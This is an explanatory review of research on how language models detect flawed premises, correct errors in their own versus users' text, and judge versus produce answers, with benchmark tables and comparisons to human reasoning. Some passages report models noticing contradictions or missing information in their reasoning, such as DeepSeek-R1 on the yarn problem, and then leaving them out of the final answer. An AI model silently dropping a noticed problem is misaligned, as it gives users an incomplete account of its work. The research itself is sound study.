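The ranking therefore depends on what is counted. Opus 5 rejected 23 flawed twins but recognized the flaw in all 30. Opus 4.8 rejected seven and recognized the flaw in 15. Sonnet 5's count rises only from three to five because it usually failed in a different way. On 14 of the 30 flawed twins, it ran the check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. In the beam problem, for example, it took the gauge reading as proof that the beam's end had stayed down. AI raters made these classifications and no human experts validated them, but comparing the returned numbers with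 the answer keys gave the same result for the recent models' 11 corrected problems.

Reasoning models had shown a more troubling form of this behavior a year earlier. One PCBench problem says that Mariah used a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but also that she used 182 yards. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction in its chain of thought, wavered, and decided that the fraction was a distraction. Its final answer used 182 yards and did not mention the conflict or the choice to ignore the fraction.

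Missing information can have the same effect. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) describes reasoning models that often notice early that a premise is missing but hesitate to commit to that judgment, and write two to four times as much as usual. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found that in about a fifth of failures on such problems, the model recognized in its reasoning that it needed to ask the user, but did not ask in its answer. Training can change this habit. Reinforcement learning has raised a very small model's success rate from almost zero to about three in four on grade-school problems with one number deleted.

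The lengths of DeepSeek-R1's replies are consistent with this. On the easy PCBench problems, it used an average of 956 tokens (word fragments) for a sound problem and 2,590 for a flawed one. When told to check, it used only 1,014 for a flawed one. The model may have written much of the extra text because it had found the contradiction but had no obvious place to report it.

### Offering "flawed" as an answer

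The original form's "cannot solve" label fits poorly when the model has just corrected and solved the problem. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with a form that instead offered "flawed", a list of defect types and a space for the reason. They did not tell the models to check anything. Each cell in the table gives the number from the original form, then the number from the new one, both run over the same period.

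| Model | Pairs | Flawed twins rejected | Sound versions solved | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

With a different form at the end of the prompt, rejections of flawed twins rose to nearly 100%, but three of the four models solved fewer sound problems. False alarms explain only some of the loss. Opus 4.8 solved five fewer sound problems and had two false alarms, while Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer and had none. Most of the lost problems therefore ended in a wrong answer or no answer, and it is unclear why changing the form should make a model worse at mechanics. Sonnet 5.5 had already rejected 27 flawed twins with the old form, so it lost slightly more sound problems than it gained rejections.

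The improvement may not come only from the word "flawed". The list of defect types works as a checklist, and asking for a reason could make a model look for one.

Opus 5's result also needs caution, because with the original form and the same prompt it rejected only 12 flawed twins in this run, after rejecting 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier ones. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its performance varies that much. With the new form, Opus 5 rejected only one more flawed twin than in its best earlier run.

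### Warnings and worked solutions

Yang and Wang also gave 13 of the models an easier set of textbook problems, including 20 pairs with a flawed premise, such as missing data or a structure that can't carry any load. The models tried these pairs first without a warning and then with one. The warning listed the kinds of defect to look for and told the model not to solve a flawed problem, and it came with the form that offers "flawed" as an option.

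A separate critique task used 21 worked solutions, each with one wrong step, along with an error-free copy of each. The model had to say whether a solution contained an error and, if so, where it first went wrong.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, no warning (of 20) | Flawed problems rejected, with warning (of 20) | False alarms with warning (of 20) | Faulty solutions detected (of 21) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
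| Opus 5.5 | 18 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 16 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Fable 5.1 | 14 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 13 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 13 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 19 | 0 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 20 | 0 | 21 |
| Opus 5 | 8 | 17 | 0 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 | 15 | 8 | 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 17 | 2 | 14 |

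Together, the models rejected 55% of the flawed problems without the warning and 92% with it. No model rejected a sound problem without the warning. The models detected 96% of the faulty solutions and identified the faulty step in all but two of those. Only GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on clean solutions, and it raised two.

The most striking cases are Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which each detected all 21 faulty solutions but rejected only about a quarter of the flawed problems when not told to look for flaws. A wrong step in a calculation may be easier to spot than a missing measurement, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a general inability to find errors is unlikely to explain the low unprompted scores, at least in mechanics.

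Even the best models missed some of these easier flaws. Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible situations in the hard set but only 18 of 20 in the easier set. This may be because a model can't solve the hard problems without doing the calculation that exposes the flaw, while it can apply a standard method to a familiar textbook problem without looking closely at the data.

### When the model knows where the flaw is

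In 2023, language models often missed errors even when told to look for them. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks such as sorting words and matching brackets. They asked five models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% of its answers correct. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on four of the five tasks, so the errors were not obscure.

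Tyen and colleagues then told the model where the first mistake was and had it try again from there. Performance improved on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong. They concluded that models could correct their reasoning but had trouble finding the mistake.

The location contains two pieces of information, though: where the mistake is, and that there is one. A model that has to decide for itself whether to revise an answer may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When it knows that the answer contains a mistake, that risk mostly goes away, because a second attempt at a wrong answer can't make it any less correct. Some of the improvement could come from this alone, even if the model gained nothing from knowing which step to change. (The position of an error is also not the only thing that can matter when the text is the model's own.)

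GPT-4's overall score rose from 39.8% when it judged a whole solution at once to 52.9% when it judged each step separately, but the models' accuracy on solutions without mistakes fell as they did more checking. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgment is another chance to raise a false alarm, so small error rates add up. Most solutions in the dataset contain a mistake, so the overall score overstates how well a model does when it reports mistakes too readily.

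Giving a model a correct answer to compare with helps it less than telling it where the error is. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding the first error in a student's solution even when they had a reference solution. The critique scores in mechanics suggest that the best models have since become much better at finding errors in worked solutions.

### Scores that leave out the hard cases

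*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) appears to confirm that models handle flaws well once they have found them. It tested 11 models on 4,623 requests for recommendations of books, films, news, local businesses and sports goods, each with a planted problem. For example, a user might want a book with type larger than 12 points when the catalog does not list type sizes. On average, the models detected the problem in 51.5% of requests. When they detected it, they scored 0.84 out of 1 for identifying the cause and 0.79 for handling it, for example by asking a question or explaining what the catalog lacks.

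These scores resemble Tyen and colleagues' result, but the two experiments select cases differently. Tyen and colleagues chose which errors to point out, whereas RPCBench points out none and counts a case toward the two later scores only if the model has already noticed the problem. A model that notices only problems that are easy to handle might therefore score very well on both, and those scores would reveal little about how it would handle the problems it missed.

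In 1,300 of the requests (28%), the user left out information the model needed. Models detected the omission in 10.0% of these requests, which therefore make up only about 5% of detected cases. Models detected the problem in 76.8% of requests that depend on information outside the catalog, and these are heavily overrepresented in the later scores.

Models rarely noticed when a request was missing information, and they also did worse on these requests after noticing the problem. Chen and colleagues multiply the detection rate by a combined score for diagnosis and handling, so dividing their result by the detection rate roughly recovers that combined score. This gives 0.0595 ÷ 0.100 = 0.59 for requests with missing information, against 0.4376 ÷ 0.515 = 0.85 for all requests.

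It is possible to work out how little the 0.84 settles. Suppose somebody told the models about every flaw, and that they would score x for identifying the cause in the cases they had missed. Their average over all requests would then be about

0.515 × 0.84 + 0.485x,

which could be anything from 0.43 to 0.92. To find the real value, a tester would have to point out the flaw in every request, including the ones that models overlook.

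Some of the missed flaws are debatable too. In one request, a shopper choosing between two weight benches wants one that can support "my weight and the plates I'm using", but doesn't say how much that is. The catalog lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and gives no limit for the other. A shop assistant might sensibly recommend the first bench without asking for a number, but Chen and colleagues label the missing number a flaw that the reply should bring up.

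Models often noticed such gaps but did not mention them. For the seven models whose reasoning was available, 27% of the flaws that appeared in the reasoning were missing from the answer, rising to 73% for flaws of missing information. Not all of these omissions are mistakes, because a model might reasonably decide that a plausible assumption is more useful to a shopper than another question. But the 51.5% measures only what models reported, which is less than they noticed.

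### The framing explanation

These results have a simple explanation in terms of how a request frames the task. It has four steps:

1. An ordinary request to solve a problem implies that the problem is sound.
2. A model that accepts this implication does not look for flaws, or treats any flaw it meets as a slip to work around.
3. An instruction to check removes the implication.
4. The model then reports flaws that it could have found before.

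The first step is hard to dispute. "How many Spanish books are there?" presupposes that the number is fixed, and a teacher who sets a problem normally means it to have an answer. The second step also has good evidence. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the yarn includes guesses about what the problem's author intended, and in the eight beam replies the model discarded the gauge reading in order to finish the job. Training may add to this. Yang and Wang cite an argument that scoring models only on accuracy rewards answering over admitting that there is no answer.

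An instruction to check usually indicates that flaws are possible, often lists the kinds to look for, and permits the model to stop. Yang and Wang tried to separate the effects of the two parts of their warning, the instruction and the new form, using five Claude models and nine of the hard pairs. The models rejected 18 of 45 flawed twins with neither part, 43 with either part alone, and 44 with both. These runs took place at different times, so the exact effects are uncertain. But the form contains no order to check anything, so its success suggests that almost any sign that a problem may be flawed is enough to increase rejections.

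The last step has another possible explanation besides framing. The instruction to look for flaws may only lower the model's threshold for reporting them, which would raise false alarms along with hits. PCBench can't distinguish the two explanations because it has no false-alarm rate.

The results in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) fit the rival explanation very well. The experiment used real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rest on a false assumption. Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions when asked for an ordinary answer. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the questions that had one and 57% of those that did not, with objections such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the flawed questions and 78% of the sound ones, so its objections did not help distinguish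 the two.

In the mechanics results, by contrast, the warning raised rejections of the easier flawed problems from 57% to 93% for models other than gpt-oss-120b, while rejections of sound problems rose from zero to less than 2%. If the warning had simply made these models more suspicious in general, they would have rejected far more of the sound problems. The gpt-oss-120b results do closely fit a general increase in suspicion, because with the warning it rejected eight more flawed problems and eight more sound ones.

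The two accounts are less opposed than they seem. Lowering the threshold for reporting a flaw causes few false alarms if the model can easily tell sound problems from flawed ones, but many if they look alike to it. Saying that the ability was present but unused can therefore mean that the model could tell the difference but its threshold was too high.

Models seem to set a high threshold for objecting when nobody mentions flaws. On 400 matched pairs from RPCBench, the models detected 49.5% of the planted problems and objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) was even more reluctant to object. It confidently answered 69.1% of questions with a false premise and wrongly declined only 0.7% of answerable ones. With so few false alarms, models have plenty of room to object more often, but whether that helps depends on how well they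 can tell flawed requests from sound ones.

Wagner found that even the small models had some information they did not use. A simple classifier that read their internal activity distinguished false assumptions from sound ones better than any of their answers did. When Wagner used such a classifier to choose which questions got the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound ones. So the models had part of the ability, as the framing explanation requires, but just asking them to check did not bring it out.

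In the stronger models too, the warning probably did more than change the threshold for rejecting a problem. It seems to have made them carry out checks they would otherwise have skipped. Without the warning, the seven models that did best on the hard mechanics problems rejected 97 of 140 flawed problems in the easier set. In 25 of the 43 they missed, the reply showed no sign that the model had examined the faulty premise. With the warning, the same models rejected 135 of the 140 and had two false alarms.

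The kind of flaw may explain why the instruction worked so much better in mechanics than on Reddit questions. A model can detect an impossible load by calculating with numbers in the prompt. It can't tell whether Neosporin is an antibiotic without a fact that the prompt doesn't contain, and telling it to check won't supply that fact. But model size could also explain the difference, because Wagner's models were much smaller than most of those in the mechanics study, and no experiment here has tested the same models on both kinds of flaw.

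## Whether the text is presented as the user's or the model's own

The flawed texts in those experiments mostly came from the user or from another model. A model may treat mistakes in its own text differently because of the text's conversational role, the label that marks it as the user's or the model's. If models check the user's text more readily than their own, they could look better at answering an argument than at producing one simply because someone else wrote the argument they answer.

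### One error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own turn. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the user's message contains the question followed by "The answer is 3", and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a turn that already begins with "The answer is 3". In Tsui's published example, the model corrects the user at some length, but when the error is in its own turn, it ends the turn without adding anything.

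The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 grade-school word problems with an error that GPT-4.1 planted in the worked solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models really made. A model judge checked whether each reply arrived at the right answer. Tsui then calculated

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when the error is the user's).

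On the word problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer in 97.4% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when it was in the model's own. This gives a blind spot score of 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 0.33, where 0 means the model does equally well in both cases and 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own turn.

Sonnet 4's average over the three sets of problems was 41.4%, compared with 64.5% for 14 open-weight models that answer without extended reasoning. The table gives those 14 models' average success rates, including for a variant in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error.

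| Problems | Error in the user's text | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Ignorance can't explain the results on the trivial questions, since the same models usually correct the user. But individual models differ widely from the average. Llama 4 Scout recovered from its own error on 97.6% of the trivial questions, and Qwen3-14B on 0.4%.

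Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also look large for a model that is bad at both versions. On the harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 18.1% of cases with the user's error and 2.0% with its own, a difference of 16 points and a blind spot of 0.89. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 went from 99.7% to 42.7%, a difference of 57 points but a blind spot of only 0.57.

### What else changes with the label

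Moving the error from the user's message to the model's turn changes its position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. The model has to write a new turn when the error is in the user's message, but when its own turn already contains "The answer is 3", the reply looks finished and the model can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the label from the position, and so makes claims about conversational role but not about authorship.

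The effect of "Wait" suggests that position matters. Adding the word reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Like a user's "Are you sure?", "Wait" doesn't indicate where the error is or what kind it is, but it turns a finished reply into an unfinished one. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

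*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) extends the comparison to agents, which record their own thoughts alongside messages from users, tools and a memory store. Agents rarely corrected a wrong claim in their own recorded thoughts, but often corrected the identical claim when it came from one of the other sources. The experiment also measured the effects of the role label and the formatting around the claim separately. The study describes relabeling as a way to diagnose the problem, not a robust defense against it. One reason for caution is that chat models tend to favor a user's assertions over their own, so a label that helps a model correct one false claim might lead it to accept another.

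### Training data as a cause

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. People who write sample answers for a chatbot to imitate seldom make a mistake halfway through and then correct it, and people who rate answers prefer polished ones. To check this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in public training datasets. In five collections of ordinary chat answers, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are also much longer, which must account for some of the difference. Companies rarely publish their training data, so these datasets are only stand-ins for what the 14 models were trained on.

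Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contain corrections. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, but the model's blind spot on the mathematical benchmark fell by 76.0%. On the word problems, its success rate after its own error rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Most of the 76.0% reduction reflects real improvement, but a small part comes from the model becoming worse at correcting the user, which also shrinks the blind spot. This happened on two of the three sets, including the word problems, where its rate of correcting the user fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

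The experiment shows that a little training of this sort can remove much of the gap. Tsui also takes it as evidence that the gap came from a lack of corrections in the original training data, but that doesn't follow, because the training could reduce a gap that had a different cause. A direct test would be to post-train the same raw model twice, once with corrections in the data and once without, and compare the results.

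### Changing the role inside the model

The steering experiment gives better evidence about cause. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error under both labels and averaged the difference to get a direction that runs roughly from "user's turn" to "model's turn". Subtracting this direction while the model processes an error in its own turn moves the activations toward what they would have been if the user had written the error, without changing the words in the prompt.

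Subtracting the direction at a strength of 3 (three times the average difference) raised Llama's success rate on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same size left the rate at 1.9%, and adding the direction lowered it to zero. Subtracting the direction raised Qwen's rate from 19.0% to 31.4%. Tsui calculated the direction from the word problems alone, but it also helped Llama on the other two sets and Qwen on the harder mathematics.

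The way these two models represent conversational role affects whether they correct an error, but it is probably not the whole explanation. With the error in the user's text, Llama succeeded in 65.2% of cases and Qwen in 89.5%, so steering at this strength closed about 38% of the gap for Llama and 18% for Qwen. A strength of 5 raised Qwen's success rate to 60.8%, but steering in the opposite direction also began to help, which makes that result harder to interpret. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along the original steering direction, so it must work in some other way.

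The direction may also combine role with position in the conversation. At a strength of 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a model's turn and then corrected the error, as if it were replying to its own text.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes a theory in which the blind spot is a mathematical property of how an error's influence spreads through attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on earlier ones. Tsui's results don't rule this out, since both fine-tuning and steering change how a model processes earlier tokens.

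### Mistakes the models really made

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted in text presented as the model's own. Tsui had a good reason to plant them, because a model that corrects the same error in the user's text evidently knows how to fix it. When a model makes a mistake unaided, it is more likely not to know how to fix it.

Tsui took wrong answers that three small models had given and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had written them. With this change, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

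Tsui calls these figures a lower bound on how many errors a model had the knowledge to catch. But they could overestimate the effect of the label, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck and the figures do not subtract the successes a plain second attempt would have brought. The samples are also small. The 4.3% represents about six corrected answers out of 138.

The two results are compatible. The label can matter a great deal when a model is able to fix an error, but models of 7 or 8 billion parameters seem able to fix only a minority of their natural mistakes. A stronger model may be able to fix more of its mistakes, but Tsui did not run this test on one.

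### Doubt without a visible error

Reasoning models have a small or negative blind spot. A version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on 600,000 reasoning traces solved 91.6% of the word problems when the error was in its own turn and 88.9% when it was in the user's. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure applies mainly to older models, or to newer ones with reasoning switched off.

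Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, examined what reasoning models do differently. They call a correction reactive if it follows an explicit error in the reasoning, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and proactive if the model questions an earlier step without a visible error. Both kinds happen within a single solution, so the terms don't exactly match reactive and proactive tasks, but the contrast is similar.

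Six standard models corrected themselves in fewer than 1% of their solutions to mathematics problems, and only 16 of those corrections in total were proactive. Each of four reasoning models made between 622 and 755 corrections, of which 22% to 35% were proactive. When standard models failed, they often drifted from the right answer through steps that each looked reasonable, so they had no contradiction to react to.

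About three in four of the reasoning models' unprompted doubts concerned reasoning that was already correct. These false alarms do little harm, because a model can recheck a sound step and keep it, losing only some time.

Kim and colleagues also cut off failed solutions by two standard models at various points, added a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer. Unlike Tsui's test on natural mistakes, this one had a control in which the model continued from the same point without the added doubt. In the control, some solutions reached the right answer when most of the work remained, but almost none did when 90% of the solution was already written. Every solution in the test was wrong, as with the marked mistakes in Tyen and colleagues' experiment, so the added doubt could not turn a right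 answer into a wrong one.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues supplies some of the evidence that Tsui's fine-tuning lacks, because it removes doubt from the training data. They fine-tuned five models, each on 800 of its own correct solutions, written without any expression of uncertainty. All five became worse at a set of 30 competition problems. The strongest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the reasoning models also made fewer proactive corrections. Training can evidently suppress self-correction as well as encourage it, though 30 problems is a small test and the experiment did not compare text labelled as the user's with text labelled as the model's own.

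### Reviewing in a new session

If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own turn, one remedy is to paste the text into a new chat, where it arrives as the user's. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 texts (code, documentation and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100%), which combine the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

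| Review | What the reviewer sees | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New session | The text alone | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| New session with the original request | The request and the text | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.7% |

The paper's first version, from March 2026, reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song has since withdrawn most of that claim, keeping only the finding that a second review works better in a new session than in the old one. The new session came first in only one of three runs, and Song excluded one run of the single same-session review because its records might not be the model's own words. The new session's advantage over a single same-session review is 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant.

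Even the result that held up is harder to interpret because the model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its new-session reviews in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared the findings with a Korean-language list of errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

Tsui's results suggest that the new session should have a larger advantage. The difference is probably because Song's same-session reviewer is explicitly asked to review its work, whereas the model in Tsui's experiment isn't asked to check anything. In the mechanics problems, asking models to check was enough to make most of them report flaws they had passed over. If asking has the same effect on a model's review of its own text, also changing the label may add little.

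### People judging their own arguments

People, too, can be more critical of an argument when they think someone else wrote it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, gave 237 people five short logic problems and asked them to choose and explain an answer to each. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation from "another participant". For one of the five, the answer and explanation were really their own, and the screen showed a different answer as their original choice.

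About half the participants later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded their results. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected arguments for invalid answers more often (66%) than arguments for valid ones (41%), so they were not just being contrary.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer to each problem, then justified it and could change it. For one problem, the researchers later presented each person's own argument as someone else's. While justifying their answers to that problem, the people who missed the switch had changed 20% of the invalid answers and 24% of the valid ones, so writing an argument evidently did not help them tell good answers from bad. When they took the same arguments for someone else's, they rejected 69% of those for invalid answers and 43% of those for valid ones. If changing or rejecting an invalid answer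 counts as a hit and doing so to a valid one counts as a false alarm, d′ rose from about −0.1 to 0.7.

To make the switch believable, though, the researchers had to tell people that they had given a different answer, so the argument seemed to contradict their own view as well as to come from someone else. Trouche and colleagues attribute the effect to this disagreement, since people examine an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a related experiment in which people judged equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their evaluation. For people, then, who an argument is attributed to may matter less than whether they already believe its conclusion.

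### The argumentative theory

These results fit an earlier theory by Mercier and Sperber. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they argue that the main function of human reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments in communication. They use "function" to mean an effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. Listeners benefit from judging other people's arguments strictly but fairly, so that they avoid being misled without missing useful information. Speakers want to convince, so they mostly look for reasons that support their own side.

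Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), explains why speakers also settle for weak reasons. Most arguments are open to many objections, and anticipating them all takes more effort than offering a passable argument and answering whichever objection the other person raises. The theory predicts that people will be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and objective when they evaluate someone else's. Trouche and colleagues found roughly this pattern, although an experiment on living people can't show why it evolved.

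A similar pattern in language models needs another cause, because models did not evolve among speakers who might deceive them. Models could have learned it from human-written text, as Tsui suggests, or from training that rewards them for stopping once an answer looks complete. The similarity is also limited. Trouche and colleagues' participants became better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, but Self-Correction Bench contains no sound answers, so it can't show whether models do too. Adding one word removes most of the blind spot in models, and reasoning models have almost none.

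Mercier's point about effort does apply to models, because it does not depend on evolution. Answering one objection is easier than anticipating them all, whether the original text is presented as the user's or the model's own.

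## Judging a candidate versus producing one

Answering one objection is easier than anticipating them all, perhaps for the more general reason that checking a proposed answer often takes less work than finding one. A model's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it judges answers and how well it produces them. If the gap is large, a supplied argument should help the model even when nothing in the prompt hints at a flaw, because it gives the model something to check.

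### From complexity theory to language models

Some problems can take far longer to solve than their solutions take to check. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route through 20 points only requires confirming that it visits each point once and that the network contains each of its 20 links. But 20 points allow 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, different round trips. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but no method is fast on every large network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP.

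A proposed route is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm an answer. Extending the argument to language models takes two more premises. First, a model has limited computation for each reply, so it may be able to check an answer that it couldn't find. Second, a supplied argument, objection or candidate answer works like a certificate, so the model only has to check it instead of searching for one. If both are true, models should do better when they respond to supplied material than when they have to produce their own.

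Both premises are less certain than the mathematics. Complexity theory describes how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, which is little evidence of what a particular model has learned to do with a page of text. A certificate also saves work only when it is correct. Someone who rejects a wrong route has hardly come closer to finding a right one, and a model that rejects a bad argument about Drug A still has to work out what the trial does show.

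### Model critiques as help for people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI researchers tested a practical use of the idea. They fine-tuned a model to criticize summaries, then asked paid labelers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. Those who saw up to eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked without them.

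People who see a list of objections might accept bad ones, so the researchers included summaries in which the writer had hidden a flaw. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of these summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so quality fell little as the number of criticisms rose.

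The labelers did better when the model searched for flaws and they only had to check what it found, although they still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. This supports the argument as it applies to people, but the model was doing the searching, which is supposed to be the hard part.

### A critic has to find the certificate

A flaw is a certificate that an answer is flawed, but a critic still has to find it. Confirming that an answer has no flaw is harder, because every possible objection must fail, and no single piece of evidence can show that. The complexity argument therefore gives no reason to expect a model to assess a memo well.

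A critique in prose may also be hard to check. "The sixth digit should be 4" is easy to confirm for a sum, but it takes some medical knowledge to see why "There was no control group" is a good objection to the Drug A memo and not to the Drug B memo. The labelers in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* agreed about which of two critiques was better around 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about which of two summaries was better. They should have agreed more often about critiques if critiques were much easier to judge.

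The same researchers compared a model's ability to tell good answers from bad with its ability to explain what was wrong. They had the model write two answers to a question, then chose between them using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw or the severity of the flaw its critique identified. A person or a program first discounted invalid critiques. Choosing by the estimates gave better answers on summaries and logic puzzles, while choosing by the critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. The outside check probably helped the critiques, though.

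The models could sometimes tell that a summary was poor without being able to explain why, and this gap was about as large in big models as in small ones. The researchers suggest that a model might judge a summary partly by its writing style, which would not help it explain the judgment. The models are four years old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but a correct verdict is still weak evidence that a model could write the critique.

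### Facts, computations and taste

The complexity argument covers only some cases in which models judge better than they produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. The Hamiltonian cycle illustrates the computational gap. The factual gap resembles the difference between recognizing a name and recalling it. A model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly but fail on "What is the capital of France?" The aesthetic gap exists when a model can recognize good writing that it could not have produced.

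Replying to the objection about Drug A could involve all three. The model has to recognize that new back pain often clears up without treatment, work out whether this undermines the company's conclusion, and choose between better and worse ways to phrase the reply.

Davidson and colleagues study the factual gap because facts are the easiest of the three to control and score. Generative utility, U_G, is the average probability that the model gives the right answer to a question. Verification utility is

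U_V = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. A model could score well by always giving the more likely verdict, so they subtract what that strategy would earn:

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α).

With little reasoning, GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for 50% of professional basketball games from around 2013, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If half the proposed scores are wrong, the share of correct verdicts, U_V, is 0.84, and U′_V is 0.34. Comparing 0.84 with 0.50 exaggerates the gap, because random guessing would get half of the verdicts right but almost none of the scores. If we instead assume that a share k of the model's verdicts are reliably correct and the rest are coin flips, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.84, so k = 0.68, and the gap is 18 points instead of 34.

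U_V and U′_V also depend on the share of wrong proposals. If only one in ten were wrong, U_V would be 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.808, and U′_V would be −0.092, meaning that a program that accepted everything would be more accurate than GPT 5.4.

Supplied candidates can still help a great deal. If two people disagree about one of these scores and one of them is right, Davidson and colleagues calculate that GPT 5.4 would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. The calculation treats the two verdicts as independent, but it suggests a real improvement on the model's 50% without candidates. If both people were wrong, however, the model could reject both scores and still be unable to produce the correct one.

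### Verification is learned first and lost last

To see how training produces the factual gap, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. The training sentences only stated the facts, while the tests required the models to answer questions about them or judge proposed answers.

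Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could produce them. At one stage, a model could confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but could not name the cure when asked. More training usually closed this gap, though never for the smallest Phi-4 model. After the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences, the ability to produce the facts fell sharply, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher point.

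One weakness is that the wrong proposals may have been easy to reject. In the published example, the model must reject Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, which it could do from what it already knows about malaria. It doesn't have to choose between Hoibalbali and another invented remedy for the invented disease. Some of the early success at verification might therefore come from recognizing that two strange names belong together. A critic needs to reject plausible mistakes, which is harder.

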